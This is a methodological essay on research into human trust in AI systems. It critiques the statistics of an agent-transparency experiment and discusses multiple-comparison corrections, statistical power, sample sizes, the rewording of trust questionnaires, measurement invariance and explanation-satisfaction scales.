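| Teaching | 4.50 (0.92) | 2.55 (1.16) | 4.90 |

Wright and colleagues published the averages and standard deviations (SD) for trust and distrust. Readers can calculate the combined score from the averages by reversing the distrust items.

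The team first ran an analysis of variance on the combined score to test whether the conditions' means differed by more than chance would explain. The p-value was .051, just above the usual threshold of .05, but the team reported a significant effect of transparency. In pairwise comparisons, the teaching condition scored 0.56 points below the feedback condition (p < .01) and 0.41 below the reasons condition (p < .05). The other three conditions did not differ significantly from one another. The team concluded that having to teach the agent damaged trust more than not seeing how it learned. However, teaching was also extra work, and participants may have rated the agent lower because of that.

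The second analysis treated trust and distrust as separate scores. It showed no effect of transparency, and the difference in trust between teaching and feedback became "marginally significant" (p < .06). Distrust did not differ significantly between any two conditions.

### Why the effect disappeared

The second analysis had two factors, the condition and the type of item (trust or distrust). To test the effect of the condition, it averaged the trust and distrust scores within each condition and compared the averages. Conditions with higher trust scores had lower distrust scores. Because the distrust scores were not reversed, these differences cancelled out, and the four averages were almost identical (3.55, 3.60, 3.65 and 3.53).

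If distrust were the exact opposite of trust, someone who gave the trust items a 6 would always give the distrust items a 2. The average of the two scores would then be 4 in every condition, even if participants did not trust one version of the agent at all. The lack of an effect on this average is therefore not evidence that transparency left trust unchanged.

The effect also appears in the same analysis as an interaction between condition and type of item, meaning that the gap between trust and distrust varied across conditions. It was 2.25 points in the opaque condition, 2.74 with reasons, 3.02 with feedback and 1.95 with teaching. Wright and colleagues present this interaction as a benefit of separating the two scores. But subtracting distrust from trust is nearly the same as reversing distrust and adding it, which is how the combined score works. The only difference is that the gap weights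 trust and distrust equally, while the combined score weights them seven to five. The F statistics, which divide the variation between conditions by the variation expected from chance alone, are therefore close, at 3.18 for the combined score and 3.07 for the interaction.

A better test of whether trust and distrust respond differently would reverse the distrust scores and then look for an interaction. That test is arithmetically identical to the one that found "no effect of transparency", where F was below 1. The experiment therefore gave no sign that transparency affects trust and distrust differently, though a study of 20 people could easily miss such a difference. The team could have examined trust alone by comparing the four trust averages in one overall test, and done the same for distrust, but they report neither test.

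### Checking the printed figures

The p-value published for the interaction does not match its F statistic. The p-value for an F depends on two numbers called degrees of freedom, which reflect how many conditions and people the test compares. The team reported F(3, 19) = 3.07 and p < .05 for the interaction, but those numbers give a p of about .053. Their figures for the combined score, F(3, 17) = 3.18 and p = .051, do agree. With four conditions and 20 people, the standard calculation has 3 and 57 degrees of freedom, which would give a p of .035 for the interaction. The method they used for the combined score has 3 and 17, which would give .056. If the 19 is a misprint for 57, the interaction is significant as stated.

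The marginal difference in trust is harder to explain. When the same people rate both conditions, the p-value depends on how their two ratings correlate. If the people who trust the agent most in one condition also trust it most in the other, individual differences drop out and the p-value falls. The published averages and standard deviations give a p of about .007 if the ratings correlate at .5, and about .044 if they don't correlate. A value between .05 and .06 requires a negative correlation, meaning that people who trusted the agent more with feedback tended to trust it less with teaching. But the result for the combined score (p < .01, with a difference of 0.62 standard deviations) requires a positive correlation above .5. A correction for multiple tests, applied only in the second analysis, could explain the discrepancy, but the team mentions none.

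The paper also has two smaller discrepancies. The team kept 79 of the experiment's 80 questionnaires after removing careless and incomplete answers, but the table of averages lists 20 people in every condition, or 80 in total. The cleaning may have applied only to the factor analysis. The team also describes the two-factor model as fitting well, but the goodness-of-fit test gave p = .010 for a dataset with one questionnaire per person, and a low p-value on this test indicates a poor fit.

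The p-values for the main results lie between .03 and .06, so a misprint or an unreported correction is enough to change which results count as significant. This doesn't show that either conclusion is wrong.

### Six comparisons, or twelve

Four conditions make six pairs. If the conditions do not differ at all, each comparison still has a 5% chance of a significant result. For six independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

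1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26

Comparing all pairs for both trust and distrust takes twelve tests, which raises the chance of at least one false positive to 46%. These figures are somewhat too high for the Army experiment because its tests are not independent. An unusually low average in the teaching condition, for example, affects three comparisons at once. The chance is roughly 20% for all six comparisons among four equally variable averages.

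One traditional safeguard is to compare pairs of conditions only if the overall test is significant. When no condition has any effect, this keeps the chance of a false positive at 5%. Applied strictly, it would have ruled out pairwise comparisons in the Army analysis, where the overall test gave p = .051.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For six tests, the threshold drops from .05 to .0083, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent. Sture Holm's improved method, published in 1979, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with .05/6, the next with .05/5, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni's correction and never yields fewer significant results.

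In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed the more lenient aim of controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. With six p-values, their method compares the smallest with 1/6 of .05, the second smallest with 2/6 of .05, and so on. The largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, and so do all smaller ones.

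The following invented p-values show how the methods differ.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | False discovery rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| .004 | .0083 | .0083 | .0083 |
| .009 | .0083 | .0100 | .0167 |
| .012 | .0083 | .0125 | .0250 |
| .030 | .0083 | .0167 | .0333 |
| .045 | .0083 | .0250 | .0417 |
| .200 | .0083 | .0500 | .0500 |
| Significant results | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Without any correction, five of the six would be significant.

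Readers cannot confidently apply Bonferroni's or Holm's method to the combined score because the team does not report exact p-values. The difference between teaching and feedback had a p-value below .01, but it would pass Bonferroni's limit or Holm's first limit only if the exact value were .0083 or lower. The difference between teaching and reasons would then need a p-value of .01 or lower to pass Holm's second limit, and the team reports only that it is below .05.

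Correcting for multiple tests makes real effects harder to detect, but researchers can compensate by recruiting more people. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), an experiment on people creating things with a generative model, planned to use Holm's method and based its sample size on a threshold of .0125, which is .05 divided by four. At that threshold, it needed about 78 people per group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, compared with 51 without the correction. It preregistered a target of 100 per group and analysed data from 486 people.

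### Whether to correct at all

Some researchers object to routine correction. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990). Correction guards against the possibility that chance explains every pattern in the data. Rothman thought this was a strange default for scientists, who assume that nature follows regular laws. Correction also makes researchers miss more real effects, and he preferred that they follow some false leads instead.

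Correction can also seem arbitrary. Suppose the Army team had run only the teaching and feedback conditions and found a significant difference between them (p = .03). If the team had added two more conditions and corrected for the extra comparisons, the same ratings from the same people would no longer have differed significantly.

The psychologist Mark Rubin argues in *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing* (2021) that whether to correct for multiple tests depends on the claim. Researchers should correct if they would claim that "transparency affects trust" when any of six comparisons was significant, because each comparison is another chance for a false positive to support that claim. If they claim only that teaching lowers trust compared with feedback, they have tested that claim once, and its error rate is 5% no matter how many other claims they test.

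Rubin's distinction is sound for a claim that researchers chose in advance. It is much less helpful when they run six comparisons and report only the significant ones, because they can always word each result as a separate claim. If the conditions had no effect on trust, roughly one in five experiments like the Army's would still produce at least one significant difference. Wright and colleagues call the difference between teaching and reasons surprising, so they probably hadn't predicted it. That is a good reason to correct for multiple comparisons here, or to treat the differences as hypotheses to test in another experiment. To their credit, they published both ways of scoring, so readers can see that the choice matters.

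*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for experiments on how AI affects human performance, recommends naming a single primary outcome before the experiment begins. Doing so would resolve much of the dispute. If the Army team had named the combined score and the comparison between teaching and feedback in advance, it would have needed no correction for that test. Rothman's argument would then apply well to the remaining comparisons, and the team could report them all as exploratory, uncorrected and with exact p-values.

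### What 20 people can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Power depends on the number of participants, the significance threshold and the size of the effect. Researchers often express effect size as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. The psychologist Jacob Cohen called 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

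| Design | Smallest *d* detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 20 people who each rate both conditions, one test | 0.66 |
| The same, with Bonferroni's correction for six tests | 0.86 |
| Two separate groups of 20, one test | 0.91 |

When the same people rate both conditions, *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. This equals the ordinary *d* if the two sets of ratings correlate at .5. The Army experiment benefited from testing everyone in all four conditions, but it could still reliably detect only fairly large effects. It would have needed 34 people to detect a medium effect with 80% power in a single uncorrected comparison. The invented loan study had two groups of 20 and would have needed 64 people in each to do the same.

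Low power makes experiments more likely to miss real effects, and it also makes the significant effects they find look too large, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose that teaching an agent really lowers trust by 0.3 standard deviations. With 20 people, an observed difference must reach about 0.47 standard deviations to be significant at .05. An experiment that observes the true difference will therefore find no significant effect, and every significant result in the right direction will exaggerate it. About a quarter of such experiments would be significant, and the average estimate among those would be about 0.6, twice the true effect.

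Wright and colleagues' estimate for teaching against feedback is 0.62. An experiment could produce that estimate by luck if the true effect were 0.3, or without unusual luck if it were 0.6, and the data are not enough to tell which happened. If the p-value was just under .01, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.15 to 0.97 points on the seven-point scale, or from a hardly noticeable loss of trust to a serious one.

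*Principles and Guidelines* accounts for the winner's curse. It advises planning for a *d* of 0.3 to 0.4 where earlier research gives no better estimate, and it sets the significance threshold for new claims about AI at .005 instead of .05. At 80% power, an experiment in which everyone tries both conditions would then need roughly 90 to 150 people, and one with separate groups would need roughly 170 to 300 per group. These standards are demanding, and nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

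### How 20 compares with other studies

Twenty people was an ordinary sample in this field a decade ago. *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) examined every paper from the 2014 edition of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Of the 606 user studies in those papers, 560 reported a sample size. The median was 18 and the most common size was 12. Seventy percent of studies had fewer than 30 people. Excluding outliers, in-person studies averaged 18 participants and remote studies averaged 197.

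Many of these were interviews or usability tests, for which statistical power is irrelevant. But Caine also found that in-person experiments in which everyone tried all the conditions averaged only 17 people. Caine gives such an experiment, with two conditions, a power of 0.49 to find a large effect. That is the power for a *d* of 0.5, which Cohen called medium. For a *d* of 0.8, the power would be about 0.87. The typical experiment therefore had more power than Caine suggests, but still only about an even chance of finding a medium effect.

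Caine thinks that small studies can be useful. For example, a small study of a new technology can be a sensible first step if others repeat it. Each extra participant adds some information, though gradually less, so there is no number at which results become valid. Reviewers still often reject papers because their samples are "too small". Caine also warns that a sample size is not appropriate merely because many others have used it.

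More recent samples are larger. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract statistics from 1,692 quantitative CHI papers published between 2019 and 2023, and found a median sample size of 40. Caine's median of 18 includes qualitative studies, which tend to be smaller, so the difference does not mean that samples doubled. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies of how people use explanations from AI systems. Their samples ranged from 3 to 680 people and averaged 95. A few large studies raise that average, and 81 of the 121 had fewer than 100 participants.

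Researchers have rarely used power analysis to calculate the sample size they need before recruiting. Ortloff and colleagues cite a count in which only 5 of 519 experimental CHI papers used it. Some recent studies of people and AI report a power analysis, but their sample sizes still vary widely.

| Study | Design | Target power | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of telling people that AI adapts their mouse settings | Everyone in all 3 conditions | 80% | 28 |
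| Effects of AI disclosure on how people judge faces | Everyone in all 6 conditions | 95% | 30 |
| Chat-based help for people who misread explanations | 6 separate groups | 80% | 320 |

From top to bottom, the studies are *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) and *Explanation Navigator* (2026). All three assume the same medium effect, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.5 between two conditions. Their sample sizes differ mostly because of their designs. Testing the same people in every condition requires far fewer participants, especially if the calculation assumes, as it did in the two smaller studies, that their measurements correlate at .5.

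By the same method, an experiment with four conditions like the Army's would need 24 people, so 20 would be almost enough, but only if the effect is medium. In the mouse study, the researchers called this assumption conservative and explained that there was little comparable earlier work. With a *d* of 0.3 instead, their calculation would have required more than 70 people. The calculation also covers only the overall test. Advice to designers usually depends on which conditions differ, which requires pairwise comparisons, and these have less power after correction.

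An adequate sample is also useful when researchers find nothing. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rank replies from versions of two language models, including versions the team had modified to better infer what users think and want. They partly defend their sample by comparing it with Caine's figures, though they give the median as 20 instead of 18. Their better argument is a power analysis, which showed that they needed 37 people for one model and 30 for the other to detect even weak agreement about which version was best. They had 50 for each and found no significant preference (p = .52 and p = .94). With these samples, they could reasonably conclude that any shared preference among users was slight.

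## How questionnaires are reworded from study to study

Many researchers change the questions before a study, as well as choosing between one Jian score and two after people have answered. They shorten a published scale, replace words in it, or write their own statements, and report the result as trust. They often have good reasons for these changes, but two people with the same attitude may then get different scores because they answered different questions.

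### Three reversed statements

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, reversed three of the eight statements in a published trust scale. They studied AI models that detect features people can understand, called concepts, and compute an answer from those concepts alone. Such a model might detect a striped chest and a white throat in a photograph and conclude that the bird is a Savannah sparrow. A user who thinks the chest is plain can switch that concept off and see whether the answer changes.

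In the first of two studies, 363 people classified ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people assigned ten photographs of birds to one of two sparrow species. Some worked without help, while others saw the model's answer alone, with six concepts, or with six concepts they could adjust. The model was right about eight of the ten items, and nobody received feedback on their own accuracy.

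| Help from the model | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, and none was significantly better than another. With birds, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no help. Adjustable concepts were also significantly better than the answer alone, but only after the team excluded the 30 of 86 participants who never adjusted a concept (86% against 79%, p = .049). Bogani and colleagues conclude that these models help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actually use the controls.

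The 531 participants who had help then rated eight statements about their trust in the model on a seven-point scale from "I strongly disagree" to "I strongly agree". The statements came from a scale that Hoffman and colleagues published for explainable AI research, and the team reversed three of them. The average rating did not differ significantly between the kinds of help in either study (p = .187 and p = .076).

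| Original statement | Reversed statement | Someone who could reject both |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs of the system are very predictable | The outputs of the system are very unpredictable | A user who is occasionally surprised |
| The system is efficient in that it works very quickly | The system is inefficient in that it works very slowly | A user who finds the speed ordinary |
| I like using the system for decision making | I do not like using the system for decision making | A user who is indifferent |

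A user who finds the model neither fast nor slow might give a 2 to both versions of the statement about speed. The original version is scored as a 2, but the new version is reverse-scored, so the 2 becomes a 6. The same opinion therefore scores four points higher with the new wording, which raises the average of the eight items by half a point. If the user also gives a 2 to both versions of the other two reworded statements, the average rises by 1.5 points in total.

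The reversals do guard against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. Only one of Hoffman's eight statements, "I am wary of the system", was unfavourable. Someone who answered 6 to everything would have scored (7 × 6 + 2) / 8, or 5.5, and seemed quite trusting. With four favourable and four unfavourable statements, the same person scores (4 × 6 + 4 × 2) / 8, or 4, the midpoint. The team also shuffled the statements, which avoids the order problem in the Jian scale.

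Because all three groups answered the same version, the rewording does not by itself favour any of them. It matters more to anyone comparing these scores with those from a study that used Hoffman's wording. It may also have made a difference between the groups harder to detect. The model's answer appeared below each email or photograph, so participants probably had little reason to call it very slow, and a statement that almost everyone rejects cannot separate people who trust a system from people who don't.

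Bogani and colleagues report neither a reliability coefficient nor a factor analysis for the eight items. They describe the trust score only as the average rating. They presumably reversed the four unfavourable items before averaging, because otherwise trust and distrust would cancel out, as happened in the Army analysis.

An experiment could test whether reversing the three items changed what the score measures. After the same task, a random half of the participants would answer the original statements and the other half the reversed ones. If the rewording made no difference, the three items would, after reverse-scoring, have similar averages in both groups and similar correlations with the five unchanged items. The team's public data already allow a partial check. If the four unfavourable items correlate much more strongly with one another than with the favourable ones, the wording has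 probably created a separate factor.

The team found one difference in trust, on the unchanged statement "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user." People who adjusted concepts agreed with it less than people who saw only the answer (medians of 3.5 versus 4 for emails and 4 versus 5 for birds). This difference, too, was significant only after the team excluded participants who could adjust concepts but never did, about a third of that group. The exclusion weakens the comparison because people who already doubt the model may be more likely to adjust its concepts. The p-values of .044 and .048 are corrected for testing eight statements, but not for testing them both with and without the exclusion, which would roughly double them. However, the same pattern appeared in both studies, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

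Even if the difference is real, it concerns the model's ability, which is part of its trustworthiness. The model was right 80% of the time, and people without help 76% and 73%. If those people count as novices, agreeing with the statement was correct, and the people who adjusted concepts underestimated the model.

### What else researchers change

Reversing items is only one way to alter a scale.

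| Change | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| New noun | Scharowski and colleagues changed "the system" to "the AI" in the Jian scale | People picture a different technology |
| Fewer items | McGrath and colleagues kept three of the twelve Jian items | Part of the construct is missing, in this case distrust |
| New response format | "Strongly disagree" replaces "not at all" | The same number stands for a different opinion |
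| Merged subscales | One average covers both trust and distrust | Readers can't see which of the two changed |
| Single item | "How much do you trust the system?" | Researchers cannot calculate alpha |
| New scale for one study | Items about a particular car or website | Results are hard to compare with other studies |

Changes to the response format are easy to overlook, but they can affect people's answers. The Jian scale's options run from "not at all" to "extremely", so someone who is slightly wary of a system might give "I am wary of the system" a 2 or a 3. If the options run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the same person may choose a 5, because they can truthfully agree that they are wary.

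The number of options matters too. An average of 4 is the midpoint of a seven-point scale but well above the midpoint of a five-point one. Researchers can convert scores from one scale to the other. A 4 out of 5 is three quarters of the way up the scale, which corresponds to 5.5 out of 7. This assumes that people spread their answers the same way on both scales, which may not be true.

Some of the field's best-known studies measured trust with single items or with items written for the study. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 1,156 articles. The most cited of these introduced LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's predictions. It did not define trust, and participants answered questions such as whether they would trust a given prediction. In another highly cited experiment, participants used a driving simulator and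 answered eight new items, including how confident they were that the car would drive the next course safely.

Borrowed items can also remain focused on their original subject. Benk and colleagues describe a study of a website that recommended spa resorts. The study measured trust partly by asking whether people worried about how the site used their data. That is a reasonable question about an online service, but a user can be unworried about privacy and still think the recommendations are poor.

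Translation can also change how a questionnaire is scored. According to Benk and colleagues, the German version of the Jian scale comes with advice to score trust and distrust separately, whereas the original treats them as opposites. A German team and an American team that follow their own version's instructions will therefore report different scores, even if their participants give identical answers.

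### How much a noun can matter

Replacing "the system" with "the AI" in a questionnaire may change people's ratings, because the name of a technology can affect how people rate it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested this in two experiments. In the first, 397 people each rated a technology described only by one of ten names from earlier research, such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "computer program", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model". The name affected how people perceived the technology's properties, including its complexity.

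The second experiment, with 622 people, reused short stories from a well-known study by Lee in which either an "algorithm" or a human manager made decisions at work. In Lee's study, people trusted the algorithm less than the manager to hire and evaluate workers, but there was no significant difference for assigning or scheduling work. Langer and colleagues used other names for the algorithm, and the name affected ratings, including trust. Two teams could therefore get different results from the same stories because one wrote "algorithm" and the other "computer program".

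This result has two possible explanations. People may trust something called AI more or less than something called a computer program, in which case the questionnaire correctly records a difference in attitude. Or the noun may change what the question means, so that people rate different qualities. For example, calling a computer program reliable may mean that it seldom crashes, while calling an AI reliable may mean that its answers are correct.

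The effect is probably weaker when people have used the system. Langer and colleagues point out that participants in many earlier studies knew little about the system except its name, so they had to judge it by that. Bogani's participants had seen ten of the model's answers before they rated it. Changing the noun only in the questionnaire, after such a task, is less of a concern than changing it in a two-sentence description of a technology nobody has used.

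### How common new and altered scales are

Benk and colleagues closely examined the 128 most cited articles in their collection, selected from each discipline in turn. Thirty-five (27.3%) used items the researchers had written themselves, and 74 (57.8%) used standardised questionnaires. The Jian scale was the most common of these, but only 17 articles used it. The others drew on 51 sources, most of which appeared in only one or two articles.

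The 57.8% can include altered scales, because an article can take its questionnaire from a published source and still change the wording. One of the most cited articles in the collection, on self-driving cars, adapted its trust items from research on online shopping. The 128 articles are also unusually influential, so the figures may not hold for the whole field.

*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers on people who make decisions with advice from AI and found that measures and study designs varied enough to threaten validity and replication. It also found that many studies did not fully build the elements of trust, such as vulnerability and positive expectations, into their tasks and questions. Some may therefore have measured something other than trust.

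*Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies and deliberately selected for more careful work by accepting only journal articles whose trust questionnaires had more than one item. Even so, 13 of the 45 gave no clear definition of trust, and three measured trustworthiness or perceived trustworthiness. Four defined trust as partly emotional but asked only about qualities such as competence and reliability.

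*Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction* (Akyurt, 2026) reviews 63 studies of AI and robots published since 2023. It records whether each study used its full scale and whether the study adapted the items, and it sorts 263 items into performance, benevolence, integrity and overall trust.

Gutzwiller and colleagues counted many unaltered uses of the Jian scale. Still, researchers alter it often enough that there is a review of how they do so. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* attributes the heavy use of trust questionnaires to their availability and ease of use. The same convenience makes the questionnaires easy to edit, although checking a new version takes another study.

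### Testing whether two versions measure the same thing

Psychologists check whether two versions of a scale are comparable by testing measurement invariance. They also use the method to compare translations, or groups of people who answered the same version. It builds on factor analysis, which treats a person's rating of an item as

rating = *a* + *b* · *T* + error

*T* is the person's trust compared with a typical user's, so a typical user has a *T* of zero. The loading, *b*, is how much the rating rises when trust rises by one unit. The intercept, *a*, is the rating a typical user gives on average.

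Researchers first check for configural invariance, which means that the same items belong to the same factors in both versions. If the original items form one factor but the reversed ones form a second, the two total scores do not measure the same thing.

Researchers then check for metric invariance, which means that each item's loading is the same in both versions. Without it, a given rise in trust produces a larger rise in ratings on one version than on the other, so they cannot compare effect sizes between versions.

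Finally, researchers check whether the intercepts match across versions, which is called scalar invariance. Without it, people with equal trust get different average scores depending on which version they answered. Comparing averages across versions requires all three kinds of invariance.

Researchers fit a model to both versions of a questionnaire at once and require first the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal. If the fit becomes much worse at either step, the versions differ in that respect. Under a common rule of thumb, a step is acceptable if the comparative fit index falls by no more than .01.

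Invented figures for the statement about speed show what can go wrong.

| Version | *a* | *b* | Typical user | User with one more unit of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works very quickly | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Works very slowly, reversed | 6.0 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 6.2 |

Suppose one team tests a model with the first version and another team tests a different model with the second. Users trust both models equally, but the second model scores three points higher on this item because the intercepts differ. Now suppose each team adds an explanation that raises trust by one unit. The item score rises by 0.8 points in the first study and by only 0.2 in the second, because the loadings differ. A reader would conclude that the explanation worked better for the first model, though it had the same effect on both.

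A scale can still be useful when a few items differ between versions. Bogani's version kept the wording of five of Hoffman's eight statements. If the loadings and intercepts of those five match across versions, researchers can use them to compare trust and let the loadings and intercepts of the other three differ. This is called partial invariance.

The tests need large samples. A two-factor model of eight items has 17 quantities to estimate for each version (eight loadings, eight error variances and a correlation), not counting the intercepts. Scharowski and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 20 people per quantity, which means at least 340 people per version. Most user studies are far smaller, so scale developers or teams that pool their data have to run the tests.

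Scharowski and colleagues' own study had enough participants, but all of them rated "the AI". The study therefore supports the adapted wording, but it doesn't show that a score of 5 for "the AI" means the same as a score of 5 for "the system".

Invariance tests can also miss a wording effect that is the same for every item. If the word "AI" adds half a point to every item, whatever people's attitude, the loadings stay the same and the intercepts all shift together, which appears in the model as higher trust. Statistics on the questionnaire alone therefore cannot always show whether Langer's participants had different attitudes or just answered differently. Researchers would need outside evidence, such as whether people also follow the advice of "the AI" more often.

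Identical wording does not guarantee invariance either. In Bogani's experiment, everyone who had the model's help rated the statement "The outputs of the system are very unpredictable". Participants who saw only the answer had seen one output for each of the ten items, while those who also saw the six concepts had seen seven per item, or seventy in all. Participants who could adjust the concepts might also have seen an answer change when they clicked. Each group could reasonably have understood "outputs" differently.

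Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire did not separate trust in the detected concepts from trust in the final answer. A participant who thought the model was poor at spotting a crested head but good at naming the species had to express both opinions through the same set of statements.

### When the original wording does not fit

Keeping the original wording can also produce bad data. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (2021), Chita-Tegmark and colleagues showed participants a robot and asked whether items from trust questionnaires applied to it. Participants judged many of the items inapplicable, but in an ordinary study they would have had to rate them anyway.

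A participant in a study of bird photographs may think that software cannot have integrity, and so answer "not at all" to the Jian item "The system has integrity". They may also answer "not at all" to "The system is deceptive", because software cannot intend to deceive. The first answer counts as low trust and the second as low distrust, though the participant meant both times that the item doesn't apply. A "does not apply" option would reveal this, but participants who used it would have scores based on fewer items than everyone else's.

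Bogani and colleagues left one item unchanged that arguably needed changing more than the statement about speed. It describes the system as very reliable and adds, "I can count on it to be correct all the time." The instructions had warned participants that the AI could make mistakes, and it was wrong about two items in ten, so anyone who understood the model well should have disagreed. The item therefore lowers the trust score of a participant with accurate expectations and raises the score of someone who trusts the model blindly, which is a serious fault if the aim is appropriate reliance.

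Aquilino and colleagues also argue that the questions should fit the system. They think people may form an emotional bond with a talking assistant but are more likely to judge a classification tool by its competence. They warn that concepts that make sense for people, such as benevolence, can mislead when researchers apply them to machines.

### New scales and the cost of having many

A researcher who finds no suitable scale can write one that fits the system, so that participants won't have to guess what the items mean. But every new scale adds to a collection that is already hard to use. Razin and Feigh (2023) describe a proliferation of constructs, models and questionnaires in research on trust in automation, with validation of very uneven quality. In response, they conducted a meta-analysis of validated questionnaires and used it to build a consensus model of trust.

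Benk and colleagues counted 51 sources for the scales. Researchers would have to study 1,275 pairs (51 × 50 / 2) to link each source directly to every other. If every study included the same few items, they would need only 51 comparisons, one between each scale and those items. The shared items would also let researchers tell whether a surprising result came from the system or from a new questionnaire.

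Aquilino and colleagues recommend both more standardisation and more measures designed for particular contexts. These aims conflict if each study must use a single scale, but a study can combine a short, unchanged core with extra items about its own system. Researchers would report the two scores separately so that the extra items did not alter the core score. The core could only include statements that make sense for almost any system, such as "I can trust the system", so it would miss some of what matters in each case.

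New items are easiest to justify when a study asks about something that general scales leave out. Bogani and colleagues needed to know whether people distrusted the concepts the model detected, its final classification or both. They could have asked participants to rate the same few statements twice, once about the concepts and once about the classification. Changing only the noun would have made the two ratings easier to compare than writing a new scale for each, though the team would still have had to check that people understood the statements the same way both times.

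## Questionnaires about explanations and transparency

Researchers also use rating scales to test whether an explanation has made a system more transparent. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* notes that authors often use transparency, interpretability, understandability and explainability interchangeably. A claim that a design "improved transparency" can therefore refer to any of these four concepts.

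| What may have improved | How a researcher could check it in the loan study |
|---|---|
| What the system discloses | Compare the explanations with how the adviser actually works |
| How informed people feel | Ask whether they understand how the adviser reaches its recommendations |
| How satisfied people are | Ask whether they found the explanations satisfying |
| What people can predict or correct | Show them new applications and ask what the adviser will recommend, or where it has gone wrong |

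Only the first is transparency in the strict sense, and researchers can check it without participants. The second is perceived transparency. Measuring the fourth requires a test with right and wrong answers.

Explanations can raise people's ratings of their understanding and satisfaction without improving their ability to predict what a system will do. Suppose an AI loan adviser weighs applicants' income against their savings. Its explanations truthfully state that an applicant's income has fallen for two years, but not that large savings can outweigh this. Participants who see these explanations rate their understanding at 5.8 out of 7 and their satisfaction at 5.6, compared with 4.1 and 4.0 for participants who see none. Everyone then predicts the adviser's recommendations on ten new applications, and both groups get six right. Both groups fail on applicants with falling incomes and large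 savings, because no explanation covered that combination. If a paper reported only the ratings, the explanations would look successful.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews in which Morais and others showed experts the explanations from a real model for diagnosing cervical cancer. Most of the experts found the charts easy to read and could identify which factors had influenced a prediction most and least, but they still could not tell from the charts how the model worked. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that understanding an explanation is not a proxy for understanding the model.

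### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed measures for a research programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. It assumed that a good explanation satisfies users and helps them form an accurate mental model, or understanding of how the system works, and that this understanding leads to appropriate trust and better performance. It proposed separate measures for the different steps so that researchers could test whether one leads to the next.

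The Explanation Satisfaction Scale covers only one step. Its definition of satisfaction, the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, already combines feeling informed with being satisfied. Users rate eight statements from 1 to 5.

| Statement about the explanation (shortened) | What agreement indicates |
|---|---|
| From it, I understand how the tool works | Feeling informed |
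| It is satisfying | Satisfaction |
| It has sufficient detail | Satisfaction |
| It seems complete | Satisfaction |
| It tells me how to use the tool | Feeling informed |
| It is useful to my goals | Satisfaction |
| It shows me how accurate the tool is | Feeling informed |
| It lets me judge when to trust and not trust the tool | Confidence in one's own judgement |

The last statement comes closest to measuring appropriate reliance, but it records only what users believe they can do. Users also can't know whether an explanation that seems complete has left out an important factor. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), warns that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

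To choose the statements, Hoffman and colleagues wrote nine candidates based on earlier research and asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting, mostly researchers and engineers, whether each was essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They used the answers to calculate a content validity ratio, which runs from −1 if no rater supports a statement to +1 if all do. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among people with doctorates. Hoffman and colleagues cite a critical value of 0.50 but consider 0.43 to 0.60 reasonably high for a sample of this size.

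These ratios are less impressive than they look, because the team counted "useful" as well as "essential" as support, while the original method counts only "essential". Raters who chose among the three options at random would support a statement two thirds of the time on average, which gives a ratio of 0.33. An average of 0.43 is not far above that.

The team dropped one candidate statement, about irrelevant details, because many raters found it confusing. It was the only unfavourable one, so a user who strongly agrees with everything now gets the maximum score of 40.

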